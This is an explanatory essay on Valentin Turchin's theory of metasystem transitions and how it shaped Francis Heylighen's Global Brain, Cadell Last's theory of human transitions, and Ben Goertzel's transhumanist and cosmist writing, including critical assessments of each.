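# Valentin Turchin's influence on transhumanism and the Global Brain idea

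## What did Turchin predict about evolution and superhuman beings?

Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), a Soviet and later American physicist and computer scientist, proposed a general theory of evolution and used it to predict humanity's future. He argued that evolution advances when separate systems come under a new, shared level of control, and that the next such step could join some people into immortal beings with linked nervous systems. Transhumanism and writing on the Global Brain contain similar ideas. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, through technology. The Global Brain is the network of people, computers and stored knowledge, seen as one system that learns and solves problems.

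Turchin earned his degree in theoretical physics at Moscow University in 1952, did research at the science centre in Obninsk, and moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow in 1964. There he created Refal, a programming language that became widely used in the Soviet Union. His work on it led him to supercompilation, a method in which one program rewrites another to make it run faster. He was also a dissident from 1968. In the foreword to Turchin (1977), *The Phenomenon of Science*, Loren Graham of Columbia University wrote that Turchin signed protest letters, circulated an essay against the remnants of Stalinism, defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1973, and lost his post in July 1974. The Soviet authorities forced him out of the country in 1977. He settled in New York and taught at City College from 1979.

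Turchin had written the book by 1970. A leading Soviet publisher accepted it and the reviewers praised it, but publication stopped when he fell into political trouble, and the book first came out in 1977, in English, in New York. The boldest version of the forecast came later, in *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Turchin wrote with his former student Cliff Joslyn for Principia Cybernetica, a collaborative philosophy project the two had just begun. The manifesto is dated October 1989 and appeared in the journal *Kybernetes* in February 1990 (Turchin and Joslyn, 1990).

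### The metasystem transition

Turchin described cybernetics as the science of relationships, control and organization in all types of objects, and it gave him a single vocabulary for cells, brains and societies. His central term is the metasystem transition, which he defined in the book's third chapter, *On the Path Toward the Human Being*. The definition starts with the part of an organism that controls the rest. Copies of this part (A1, A2, A3 and so on) accumulate and join into a single whole. By trial and error, a new subsystem, X, forms and controls them. X and the A's together make up a metasystem, and the transition is the passage from the separate A's to this metasystem.

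Turchin added that a rudimentary X appears while the A's are still few, and that the A's then multiply because X makes more copies useful. He called this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level. His example was the human cerebral cortex, the presumed store of associations, which expanded once the brain had a mechanism for controlling them.

Turchin also gives each transition a short formula in which control of an old activity is a new activity. His sequence runs from the single cell to society.

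| What comes under control | New activity | Turchin's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the parts of a cell | Movement | Cilia and flagella set the parts in motion |
| Movement | Irritability (simple reflex) | A stimulus at one point of the cell spreads to the parts that move it |
| Irritability | Complex reflex | A nerve net stands between the senses and the muscles |
| Reflexes | Associating | An animal salivates at a whistle that used to accompany food |
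| Associating | Thinking | A person with no hammer drives a nail with a bust of Napoleon |
| Thinking | Culture | Language holds models of the world that a whole society improves |

The step from reflex to association shows the mechanism. In an animal that has only reflexes, every link between situation and action is present from birth, a condition that Turchin (1991) called the stage of the ant. Food makes the animal salivate, and no experience can change that link or add another. If the brain can form new links and a whistle always accompanies the food, the two become joined in one representation, Turchin's word for a state of the nervous system that reflects some part of reality. This joint representation triggers salivation because it includes the food, and after enough repetitions the whistle alone can activate it. The old reflex remains, but a new process, associating, makes and unmakes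 links and so determines when the reflex fires.

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin argued that at each evolutionary transition, something that outside conditions used to determine becomes variable and open to trial and error. At the level of thinking, associations become variable. An animal can associate only things it has experienced together, whereas a person can choose to connect a nail with a bronze bust, picture the result and then act.

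The sequence had critics from the start, some of them friendly. Graham expected readers to ask whether the book ever makes its key terms clear. Joslyn (1986), in *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, admired the unifying idea but objected that Turchin wrote of "Nature" as if it had tasks, and that he ignored information theory. Joslyn also doubted the last step, because a metasystem should come after its parts, and mind and culture probably arose together. He tried a formal version that divides a set of subsystems into a smaller number of groups, but it leaves out control, the theory's main subject.

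Another problem is how broadly the theory defines a metasystem transition. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin counted the stone-tipped spear, farming and metal smelting as metasystem transitions. *The Metasystem Transition*, a later Principia Cybernetica summary that he wrote with Joslyn, adds a conscript army and the Fortran programming language, and allows a transition in which only one system comes under control. The concept is so broad that it is hard to think of any growth in complexity that would count against the theory. It works better for ordering known history than for predicting the next event.

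### From society to super-being

Turchin based his forecast on his account of the step to culture. In his view, language carries messages and also lets people build models that no brain could hold unaided. He imagined a primitive scout who watches a cave, bending a finger for each enemy who goes in and straightening one for each who comes out, to keep a count the scout could not hold in memory. Because all members of a society can use and improve such models, Turchin regarded language as a common extension of all their brains. Ants have nothing like it. He was willing to call the anthill a single organism, but he considered it an evolutionary dead end because joining ants together does not bring their brains into contact.

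In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin mostly used "super-being" to mean society as it already exists, with people and their artefacts as its body and culture as its physiology. He discussed physical union only in the last chapter. He had no doubt that nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, perhaps fairly soon, and that some higher control would form over the joined network. Individual minds might persist, with that control as something alien above them, or they might merge. He thought merging was both likelier and more attractive, since the merged consciousness could in principle live for ever. He offered people now alive almost no hope of immortality. He thought they survive in what they create, but he rejected personal resurrection, writing that, like the apes before them, "people are not worth resurrection". His only qualification was that consciousness was still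 a riddle and might bring surprises.

The Manifesto changed that answer and used "super-being" more narrowly, for people who have physically joined by connecting their nervous systems. It starts from language, which already integrates people into societies. Turchin and Joslyn expected this integration to continue in two dimensions. In "width", existing cultures would grow into a world society with a world government and bring the biosphere under human control. In "depth", individuals would become super-beings, and in this way a single person could escape death.

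The escape depends on Turchin and Joslyn's view that a human being is a form of organization of matter, with consciousness at the top of its hierarchy of control. They held that this organization can survive a partial and perhaps a complete change of material. They called this cybernetic immortality, to distinguish it from the religious immortality of the soul and the "creative" immortality of a person's works. They did not say how much of the organization has to persist, or why a copy in new material would be the same person rather than a successor. In their view, immortal persons would also change, just as genes last by mutating, and future persons might differ from present ones as much as people differ from viruses.

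Turchin and Joslyn argued that evolution should lead there because human death is "an evolutionary absurdity". Under natural selection, novelty comes from genes and is tested in bodies, so old bodies have to die to make room for new ones. In human culture, the brain itself produces novelty, so its death after a few decades is a waste.

Turchin and Joslyn held that integration would have to be voluntary, and they expected few people to join, because the will to immortality varies greatly between people and the effort would demand sacrifices, beginning with a vehement drive to develop science. The rest would live on as "human plankton", much as simple organisms survived after complex ones evolved. Yet the small integrated part would eventually control the universe. They reasoned that a voyage to another star might take ten or fifty generations, and that those who decide to make it must live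 to enjoy the reward, which only immortals can do. They admitted that these ideas were still abstract and vague. In *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, a 1993 Principia Cybernetica reworking with Francis Heylighen, they left open whether the result would be one being or a society of beings.

### Cells, values and freedom

Much of this depends on a comparison between cells in a body and persons in a society. Turchin thought this likeness went deeper than the one between a crane and an arm, because the same laws of control operate at every level. He also saw it in statistics showing that population, production and science were growing at rates of roughly 1 to 2 to 4, which he compared to the growth of a body, its muscles and its brain. But his own third chapter weakens the comparison in two places. The six formulas leave out the union of cells into an organism, and Turchin explained that this union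 concerns structure alone and has no functional description. A forecast about the physical union of persons depends on that case, so the six steps support it less than they seem to. Turchin also wrote in that chapter that subsystems, such as muscle and nerve cells, specialize when they join and lose the abilities they needed for independent life, which is a grim prospect if applied to people. He knew that a crude version of the analogy could lead to a fascist-type state, and replied that the possibility of vulgarizing a theory does not refute it. That is true, but the loss of independence is part of the theory as he stated it.

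Turchin was careful in moving from what evolution favours to what people should want. He denied that science can set anyone's highest goal, just as train timetables can't help a traveller who does not know the destination. He predicted that ethical teachings at odds with the direction of evolution would die out, then asked why anyone should care. His answer was the will to immortality. In his view, people protest against death, but science has made the immortal soul hard to believe in, so the remaining way to achieve immortality is to make a lasting contribution to cosmic evolution. He granted that accepting this takes an act of will that logic cannot compel.

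The argument therefore depends on how common the will to immortality is, and the two texts disagree about this. The book treats it as a norm of the human personality, while the Manifesto says it varies so widely that probably only a small part of mankind will act on it. Yet Turchin and Joslyn also wanted cybernetic immortality to supply the ultimate values of a global civilization, which it can hardly do for a majority who do not want it. The claim of "absurdity" has a related flaw, because death can be absurd from evolution's standpoint only if evolution has a purpose. By Graham's account, Turchin's theory has no goals, only variation and selection. Joslyn had criticized this way of talking about evolution three years before he signed the Manifesto.

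Turchin gave most attention to the conflict between integration and freedom, having lived under totalitarianism, which he saw as a failed attempt to resolve it. He argued that totalitarianism unites people by destroying the individual, and so destroys its own source of creativity. He considered pure individualism the opposite error and thought each led to the other. For a solution, he again drew on the analogy of cells, which keep metabolizing and dividing within a body that lives through these functions. He thought the corresponding function of a person was the creative act of free will, so a super-being must preserve that act as its inviolable foundation.

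If Turchin is right, a super-being that crushed its members would stop developing, but it might still form and last. He called ant society absolutely stable, and he worried about a human equivalent, contented and unchanging, like those in the novels of Zamyatin and Huxley. He wanted guarantees that no level of control would ever become the final one. He could not say whether such guarantees were possible, and hoped instead that people would go on wanting to develop.

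The choice to join is also less free than it sounds, because the Manifesto predicts that those who stay out will be unable to compete with those who join, with the whole cosmos as the battlefield. Turchin and Joslyn named no protection for people who decline, beyond a general duty to preserve the species and the ecosystem.

### Machines, and doubts about humanity

Computers have a large but subordinate place in the book. Turchin treated industrial automation as a metasystem transition. Engines had replaced muscle, and now machines were coming to control the engines, which gave production "the character of an autonomous, self-controlling system". In the last chapter, he expected that if scientists first fully formalized their language, machines would sort scientific information and later set up experiments on their own under general guidelines, while people would continue to do the creative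 work.

That last claim follows from Turchin's definition of creativity, under which an action is creative only when it goes beyond the existing system of control. Whenever someone finds the system in an activity, a machine can in principle take it over, and people move up to whatever is still creative. The definition rules out creativity inside a fixed framework, for a computer as for a writer of stereotyped articles, but it does not show that a machine could never step outside its framework. Turchin did not discuss that possibility in the chapter. The superhuman mind he forecast is made of people, and when he and Joslyn later described computers as control hierarchies, they put the human user at the top as a matter of course.

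Turchin was not sure that humans were suitable for integration. In the same chapter, he wrote that the arthropods seem to have entered an evolutionary dead end and that perhaps humans have too. Humans may be "unsuitable material for integration", or life on Earth may have taken a wrong course from the beginning and left the task to other forms of life elsewhere. He advised preserving as many variations as possible and closing off no path irreversibly. In 1989, Turchin and Joslyn still warned that humanity would reach a dead end if it rejected integration or let integration suppress freedom, but they no longer asked whether human beings were the right material.

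### Three kinds of evidence for influence

Three kinds of evidence can link later writers to Turchin's ideas: collaboration, citation and resemblance. Collaboration is the strongest, because a collaborator encountered his thinking directly. Joslyn was his student, his reviewer and his co-author. Even so, a joint text does not show who contributed what, and Joslyn at first objected to the pantheism that went into the Manifesto. A citation proves that a writer knew of the work, but the writer's argument may not depend on it. Resemblance alone proves very little, because Turchin was working in an old tradition. Graham named Spencer, Bergson, Vernadsky and Teilhard de Chardin among the many authors with comparable schemes, and Turchin quoted Teilhard, the French thinker who saw mankind as the leading shoot of evolution. A later author who imagines humanity growing into a single mind may have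 taken the idea from Teilhard or arrived at it independently.

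## How did Francis Heylighen turn Turchin's theory into the Global Brain?

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist who trained as a physicist, worked with Turchin for years and has described how Turchin's idea led to his own. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, he recalled that around 1991 he, Turchin and Joslyn wanted a hypertext system for their joint project, but none existed. Then he came across Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web, whose pages and links looked to him like concepts and associations in a brain. He "immediately connected that to the idea of Valentin Turchin", the super-being, and concluded that the Web might become the super-being's brain. He was recalling events from thirty years earlier, but the record of the collaboration fits his account.

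### From Principia Cybernetica to the Global Brain Institute

In 1990 Heylighen joined the Principia Cybernetica Project, which Turchin and Joslyn had started a year earlier. The name alludes to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Whitehead tried to give mathematics a foundation. The three men wanted to do the same for cybernetics, which Heylighen considered a mishmash of separate theories. In 1993 they opened a website, the Principia Cybernetica Web, and linked each page to related ones to form a network of concepts. Two years later they co-edited a journal issue on metasystem transitions. A photograph on the site's *Editorial Board* page shows all three at a meeting in Washington in 1996 with Johan Bollen, Heylighen's doctoral student.

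Also in 1996, Heylighen and the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group. Turchin joined, as did most others then writing on the subject. In *Francis Heylighen*, a profile of his co-founder, Goertzel recalled that the Group began with about ten people who were "not particularly chatty", so they later let others in. Heylighen thanked Turchin for contributing material to the Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, though Heylighen wrote the answers himself.

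The Group held its first workshop in Brussels on 3–5 July 2001, with attendance limited to thirty people. The Global Brain Workshop's announcement, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), lists agreeing on a definition of the Global Brain as one aim. Joslyn and Goertzel sat on the committee and gave talks, but the schedule does not list Turchin as a speaker. According to Goertzel, Turchin was by then spending most of his time on his own research and a company, Supercompilers LLC.

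The Global Brain Institute opened in 2012, two years after Turchin's death, as part of the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), Heylighen's research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. A donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation paid for it, according to CLEA's *global brain and the future information society*. Turchin's personal involvement was therefore mostly in the 1990s, and greater in Principia Cybernetica than in the Global Brain Group.

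### What came from Turchin and what came from others

Heylighen never presented the Global Brain as Turchin's invention. His history of the idea, Heylighen (2012), *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, sorts its sources into three traditions. In the first, society is an organism. The philosopher Herbert Spencer developed this comparison at length in the nineteenth century but found nothing in society that corresponded to a brain. In the second, thinkers sought a universal store of knowledge. In 1935 the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet imagined people reading any document on a personal screen from their armchairs, and H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that he called a "world brain". In the third, thinkers looked forward to a higher consciousness. The main figure was Teilhard de Chardin, who called the planet's network of thought the noosphere. Peter Russell, a physicist interested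 in Eastern religions, later coined the term "global brain" for a similar vision.

Heylighen complained that these writers did not explain how or why a new level of organization would arise. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, for example, pointed out that the brain had 10 billion neurons and the Earth almost as many people. Heylighen called this a coarse analogy and noted that the accepted figure for neurons had since risen to 100 billion.

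Heylighen credited Turchin with starting the approach that could supply the missing explanation, which he called evolutionary cybernetics. It uses variation and selection to explain how levels of control arise. The French systems scientist Joël de Rosnay independently developed a similar evolutionary scheme, with a planetary brain for a global organism he called the cybiont. In the FAQ, Heylighen named de Rosnay and Mayer-Kress as possibly the first to link the global brain to the Internet. He also told Wilson that he had heard of Teilhard before he met Turchin, and that at school he had already worked out a principle of selection covering physical, psychological and cultural systems. Someone would probably have described the Internet as a global brain without Turchin, but Heylighen took from him a theory of levels, though he found even that incomplete. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen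 (2007) listed Turchin among writers whose accounts of society as an organism stayed mostly "on the level of metaphor".

### The free-rider problem

The first gap in Turchin's theory concerned conflict between individuals. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), Heylighen and Donald Campbell, a social scientist who worked on evolution, asked whether evolution really tends to join competing individuals into a larger whole. They took a position between Turchin, who treated society as a super-being, and William Powers, who held that no control system exists above the individual. Powers argued that control requires a goal, a sensor and a way to act, and that society as a whole has none of these. Heylighen and Campbell defined social control more loosely, as any constraint that makes people act more for their group's benefit than they otherwise would.

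Their example of the problem was a forest. A tree that grows slightly taller takes light from its neighbours, so they grow taller too. In the end, all the trees have used resources to grow taller and get the same light as before, but any tree that stopped would be shaded by the others. Cooperation faces a similar threat. Free riders benefit from what the group produces without contributing, so they do better than cooperators, multiply, and gradually undermine the cooperation.

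Selection between groups could favour the more cooperative ones, but it works slowly because a group has many more possible combinations of behaviour than an individual has options. If each member can behave in two ways, a group of ten has 1,024 possible combinations, which evolution searches much more slowly than an individual's two options.

Heylighen and Campbell's answer was shared control. In an ant colony, the workers are close relatives and cannot reproduce, so a worker cannot spread its genes by rebelling. People need another form of control, and Heylighen and Campbell found it in culture, drawing on a model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which learners tend to adopt the majority belief around them. This pressure to conform makes people within a group more alike and increases the differences between groups. Groups whose beliefs favour cooperation can then replace the rest.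 A free rider is usually alone in the group and so faces the full pressure to conform. People who share rules about cooperation can still specialize, some as hunters and others as gatherers.

In his 2012 history, Heylighen extended the argument to the whole planet, reasoning that as communication spreads, cooperation should spread to larger and larger groups. This step is weak because conformity spreads bad rules as readily as good ones. The mechanism therefore depends on selection between rival groups, and a single world society would have no rivals. Heylighen and Campbell had also observed that solidarity within a group tends to go with hostility to outsiders, and they expected the path to world-level integration to be "long and difficult".

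### A web that learns

The second gap was the lack of a concrete model of the Internet's role. Heylighen argued in 1996 that the Internet was going through steps like those in Turchin's account of the nervous system. The Web then had only the links that authors put into their pages. Heylighen and Bollen designed rules that would let readers change those links. They based the rules on Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the things it connects are active close together in time (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996, *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*).

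Every link has a strength, and each page displays its ten strongest links. When a reader goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1 point. If the reader then goes to page C, the link from B to C gains 1 point, and the link from A to C gains half a point although nobody has used it. The reverse of each link a reader follows also gains 0.3 points.

Suppose page A displays a link to B but not to C, the link from A to C starts near zero points, and the weakest displayed link has 9. Twenty readers then go from A through B to C. The link from A to C gains 10 points and overtakes the weakest displayed link, so page A displays it as a shortcut. Each reader who takes the shortcut adds a full point to it. If the shortcut is useless, readers ignore it and other links replace it on the list. If it is useful, readers may continue from C to D, and a link from A to D begins to grow.

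Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules in 1995 on a network of 150 common English nouns, initially connected by weak random links. Each visitor saw one word with ten others below it, chose the one most strongly associated with it, and then did the same for the chosen word. Two runs drew more than 600 volunteers each, who made about ten choices on average before leaving. The list for "mind" began with "table", "order", "figure" and "party" at the start, and with "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view" after 4,200 choices across the network. Related words also formed clusters, such as one for time that included "day", "week", "period" and "century". Of the twenty strongest links in the second run, at least six had gained points from the indirect rules before readers began to choose them.

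The groupings in the two runs overlapped by 76%, although the links started from different random strengths. Bollen and Heylighen did not consider this conclusive, since two runs are a small sample and such networks are hard to compare. They also found that words with many incoming links drew most of the traffic, so the network had little chance to learn about less popular words. The rule for reverse links, which they used only in the second run, reduced this problem.

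These results show that simple rules can collect common associations from people asked to supply them, but not that such a web would help readers find documents faster or that it would think. Using the rules across the whole Web would also have required changing how servers communicate. In the FAQ, Heylighen still described this as a future task that would need agreed standards, and he compared the approach to Amazon's recommendations, which he considered a simpler, related method. Goertzel saw a change of philosophy in the experiments. He thought Turchin had a more "elitist" vision, in which brilliant scientists refined one another's concepts, while Heylighen and Bollen combined everyone's opinions and expected the errors to cancel out.

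### Coordination without a controller

Heylighen's third addition was stigmergy, a concept from the study of insects in which one agent leaves a trace in a shared medium and the trace prompts others to act. For example, a termite drops mud containing a scent that attracts other termites. They drop their own mud in the same place, and a mound rises without any termite having a plan of it. Heylighen's favourite human example is Wikipedia, where an unfinished article prompts strangers to extend or correct it. He contrasted stigmergy with coordination in a brain, where a neuron signals only to the neurons it is connected to. The learning web works more like a brain, while public posting is closer to stigmergy.

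With stigmergy, Heylighen moved far from Turchin's metasystem, which has a controlling subsystem X. In the FAQ he wrote that no person, organization or computer controls the Global Brain. He explained the change to Wilson by contrasting the older cybernetics, which assumed a system with a clear boundary and a control mechanism on top, with computer models from the 1980s onwards, which showed order arising among many simple agents. For Heylighen, a shared constraint or medium can replace X.

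The new version suits the Internet much better, but it makes a metasystem transition harder to recognize. If a shared medium is enough, a market or a language might count as one. Stigmergy also does little to explain conflict. A trace can attract harmful additions as easily as useful ones, and the same feedback amplifies both.

### How the forecast changed

In August 1993, Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin rewrote the Manifesto's forecast in *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*. A comparison of the two Principia Cybernetica texts shows that they cut the statements that people who stay out will live on as "human plankton" and "will not be able to compete". They also called the cosmos an "arena for evolution" instead of a "battlefield". But they kept the phrase "human plankton" in a question about crowding people into rockets, and they still expected a small integrated part of humanity to control the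 universe. All three men signed the page, so it is impossible to tell who asked for the cuts.

They also gave machines a larger role. The new version describes brain-computer hybrids connected to each other and to machines, so that the death of one biological component no longer means the death of the whole. They called this a way for an individual to achieve immortality. But if the component is a whole person, that person can die even though the system survives.

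By the time of the FAQ, Heylighen expected almost everyone to join. He compared those who might stay outside to hermits, or to the few people who refuse to own a telephone, and saw no reason not to tolerate them if they did no harm. He also thought rival global brains were very unlikely to last, because the less successful one would have to open up to the other, as he believed had happened in the Cold War. The forecast still depends on competition, since groups outside the network must imitate those inside or fall behind, but now they can catch up. Much of this change is probably because going online requires no surgery and no unusual will to immortality.

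In his 2012 history, Heylighen then attributes the inclusive version to Turchin, who he says predicted that humans would form "a global superbeing" by directly connecting their nervous systems. This is a fair, if compressed, reading of *The Phenomenon of Science*, but it does not fit the Manifesto or the 1993 page that Heylighen signed, both of which express doubt that all of humanity will unite. The summary also leaves out immortality. It makes Turchin seem more egalitarian than he was in 1989.

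### Cadell Last's theory of human transitions

Cadell Last, a researcher at the Global Brain Institute, applied the theory to human history. Turchin had counted many inventions as metasystem transitions, but Last (2015) recognized only three large ones in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* and proposed that each combined a new energy source with a new information medium. The energy supports the larger organization, and the medium lets people coordinate it.

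| Organization | Energy | Medium | Size of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunting | Spoken language | Typically 100–250 people |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Farming | Writing | From 1,000 to as many as 100 million |
| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing press | Up to 1–1.5 billion |
| Possible fourth level | Solar or nuclear energy | Internet | 8–12 billion |

In the industrial case, printing spread the technical knowledge needed to exploit coal and oil, and the new energy freed more people to read and add to that knowledge. Last also argued that each level controls more territory and arrives faster than the one before. The hunting transition took hundreds of thousands of years or more, farming took thousands, and industry has taken centuries.

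This is more specific than Turchin's scheme, and it gives historians something to check. But the pattern is less regular than the table suggests. Last held that the new medium always comes before the new source of energy is stable, yet writing appeared thousands of years after the first farms. His claim holds only if farming did not become "stable" until people could keep written accounts. Three cases chosen in hindsight are also weak grounds for predicting a fourth. Last admitted to having "more questions than answers". The largest gap is that every metasystem needs new controls, and he acknowledged that he could not say whether the next ones would resemble the United Nations, the European Union, stronger local government or something new.

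### Are such transitions too rare?

The main objection to all these forecasts comes from biology, and Heylighen raised it himself. Major evolutionary transitions are rare because each needs elaborate controls against exploitation. Heylighen and Campbell cited the biologist Leo Buss's figures on the union of cells, the case Turchin used as his model. Of 23 groups of single-celled organisms, 17 have multicellular members, but only three of those, the plants, fungi and animals, developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species. Human beings also waver between solidarity and selfishness. Heylighen concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism and that fundamental obstacles remain.

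Heylighen offered two replies besides conformist pressure. The first came from the evolutionary theorist John Stewart, who argued that even a selfish ruler gains from a thriving community. A warlord who only plunders will lose to rivals, so warlords have reason to suppress theft and build institutions. The second was that people who share knowledge still have it, unlike food or land, so free riding on the Web does the others little harm. People who write a blog entry or publish a program often do so for their own purposes, and gain reputation and suggestions in return.

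That is a good argument about knowledge, but it does not cover the atmosphere or a fishery, where one user's gain harms everyone. Heylighen conceded to Wilson that global warming was a case where the system "doesn't work that well". Wilson also argued that a system becomes well adapted as a whole only if something selects it as a whole, and that cooperation at the global scale mostly does not exist yet. Heylighen answered that the news hides successes such as international science, and that neighbours who adapt to one another can produce order across an entire system. He added that a society can replace a failed regime without dying, as Belgium does when it changes governments. Wilson replied that companies do die, and that most business innovation comes from the newcomers that replace them. They left the matter open. Wilson's point about selection is harder to answer for a Global Brain,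 since there is only one planet and nothing to select it against.

In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, David Ronfeldt instead criticizes Heylighen's approach as "too organismic". He would focus less on identifying society's organs and more on its forms of organization.

### Heylighen's work in 2026

Heylighen is now research director of the Center Leo Apostel. His university page, *Francis Heylighen*, describes Principia Cybernetica as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death, but he has kept its central claim that humanity is undergoing a metasystem transition towards a Global Brain. He also writes increasingly about the noosphere, by which he means the space where ideas circulate, as distinct from the network of machines that carries them. *Glossary of concepts related to Evolutionary Worldviews, Noosphere and Human Energy*, which Heylighen, De Bruycker and colleagues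 wrote with a group called Human Energy, presents evolutionary progress as an answer to meaninglessness and despair. Turchin and Joslyn had given that role to cybernetic immortality.

Heylighen now also writes about artificial intelligence. The 2026 posts in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, include "Cultivating the Noosphere" (March) and "The Next Transition: Beyond Thinking" (April), subtitled "AI and the future of humanity". In the FAQ, he had dismissed the fear that machines would replace people. He argued that evolution builds on what already works, so a brain with added technology will always surpass technology alone, and that the Global Brain's goals will be humanity's. Susan Schneider is less confident. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she argues that advanced AI systems will connect people and devices into one or more global brains that evolve their own goals,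 and she asks how anyone could control them.

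## What did transhumanists and cosmists take from Turchin?

Among transhumanists, Ben Goertzel has the closest known link to Turchin. He has been a member of the Global Brain Group and has chaired Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. He worked with Turchin, wrote about him, used his central concept and dedicated a book to him. Goertzel gives machine minds a larger place than Turchin did in his own writing, so his account of Turchin still needs checking.

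### Selling supercompilation

The two men knew each other in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when both lived in northern New Jersey and were trying to bring supercompilation to market. A supercompiler traces how a program would run while some of its input is still unknown, and records the general states the program can reach and the steps between them. It then uses this record to generate a new program that omits any step whose result is already certain. For example, it can reduce a routine for raising numbers to any power to two multiplications if the power is always 3.

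*Profile of Valentin Turchin* (Goertzel, 2000) describes the company that Turchin set up to sell a supercompiler for the programming language Java. Goertzel saw the supercompiler as an application of the metasystem transition, since one program takes control of the workings of another. He reported a promise that Java programs would run 100 times faster, though his opening paragraph says "dozens of times", and he concluded that the Internet would become "100 times smarter". That doesn't follow, because a faster program gives the same answers sooner. Goertzel was helping to commercialize the technology in those years, and parts of the profile read like an advertisement.

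The collaboration was therefore about a product. But Goertzel and Turchin also talked about immortality, artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mathematics, so Goertzel had a good chance to learn what Turchin thought late in life. It is easier to check what Goertzel attributed to the 1970 book.

### An artificial mind or joined people?

The profile calls Turchin "the first of the cyber-gurus". According to Goertzel, Turchin foresaw that computers and communication technology would produce "a unified emergent artificial mind" with abilities beyond humanity's. A global superorganism with its own desires would form and would integrate human beings to an uncertain degree.

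The book gives this reading little support. Turchin discusses computers at some length in the last chapter, but he introduces them as a way to manage scientific literature. Journals had published about six million articles and were adding 500,000 a year. He cited American estimates that 10 to 20 percent of research and design work was unnecessary because someone had already done something similar. Machines would store, sort and select this information. The "super-brain" of the chapter is science itself, and it belongs to "the super-being which is humanity as a whole". Turchin also forecasts the direct connection of nervous systems in this chapter, so the book agrees with the Manifesto on the main point, that the higher mind consists of people.

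Turchin still took the idea of direct brain links seriously in 1996, when *Wired* magazine printed a spoof interview with a fictitious Dr. Viermenhouk. Viermenhouk mocked Heylighen for wanting to plug people into a super-brain and argued that language and email already connected them well enough. Heylighen found it funny, but Turchin did not. Goertzel's *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence* reproduces a message in which Turchin wrote that the spoof's author seemed outraged by "the very idea of direct (not through language) brain links" and was probably speaking for the majority. Heylighen's later version of the Global Brain needs no surgery, which makes it closer to Viermenhouk's position than to Turchin's.

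In another message from the same discussion, about people's values, Turchin described an "optimistic scenario" in which "militant individualism" would cause a calamity terrible enough to force drastic changes but too mild to destroy humanity. The philosophy of Principia Cybernetica might then prevail.

A month after the profile, Goertzel gave a more accurate account in *The Principia Cybernetica Project* (2000). He wrote that Turchin expected technology to link people in new ways, and so to change society, then the mind and even the body. The profile probably mixes Turchin's forecast with Goertzel's own. After quoting Turchin's worry that humans may be a dead end and that "other forms of life" may have to take over, Goertzel adds, "Digital life, perhaps?" He was exaggerating a real change, however, because by 1997 a Principia Cybernetica page carrying Turchin's name described how a person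 and a computer might merge.

### Metasystem transitions in Goertzel's own work

In his essay on global Web intelligence, written in about 1996, Goertzel predicted that a "World Wide Brain" would emerge in two phases. First, the Web would become a mind separate from human beings, who would interact with it through screens and virtual-reality headsets. Later, most or all people would be drawn into it, either by a physical connection or because they did so much of their work and leisure online.

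Ben Goertzel compared a web page that contains program code to a small group of neurons, and the links between pages to the connections between those groups. He argued that if enough programs interacted in the way his "psynet" model described, they would settle into a pattern with a memory and thoughts that nobody had programmed. In that model, a mind is a community of processes that keep transforming one another. He conceded that no experiment had specifically confirmed the model.

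Little of Ben Goertzel's idea of the global brain came from Turchin. Goertzel recalled in an essay that he first met the idea in Peter Russell's book, which he found in a bookshop in the early 1980s and classed with good science fiction. He remembered the book years later, after the idea of a Web mind had occurred to him. He names Turchin in the essay as one of several people who had independently presented the idea of a global superorganism.

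Goertzel adopted the metasystem transition, but loosely. The essay defines it as the change in which a former whole becomes a part, as when a personal computer comes to depend on a network. The profile defines it as the point at which a whole comes to dominate its parts. Neither definition mentions the new controlling subsystem that Turchin's requires, and it is hard to say what would play that role for a networked computer.

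The term "metasystem transition" plays a larger role in Goertzel's book *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001). Reschke's review, also titled *Creating Internet Intelligence*, described the book as a vision of how artificial intelligence and the Internet might become society's electronic brain, together with the beginnings of an implementation. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Goertzel predicts that an intelligent Internet will work its way into human affairs, "yielding, eventually, another Metasystem Transition". Machine and human intelligence would then form one system, and the human race as we know it would become obsolete.

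Turchin's theory places Goertzel's forecast in the history of life, as a step after the first many-celled organisms and the first societies. But Turchin expected people to join together and a higher control to then form over them, whereas Goertzel expected the machine mind to form first and people to join it. The order matters for freedom because people who join an existing mind have less say in what it is like.

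### *A Cosmist Manifesto*

*A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) sets out a "practical philosophy" of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. Goertzel dedicated the book to his friend Turchin, who died the year Goertzel finished it. In the dedication, he calls Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* one of the most elegant statements of cosmist scientific philosophy. He adds that he "never explicitly discussed" cosmism with Turchin, but had rarely met anyone more cosmist in attitude. The label is Goertzel's own, so it is not evidence that Turchin saw himself as a cosmist.

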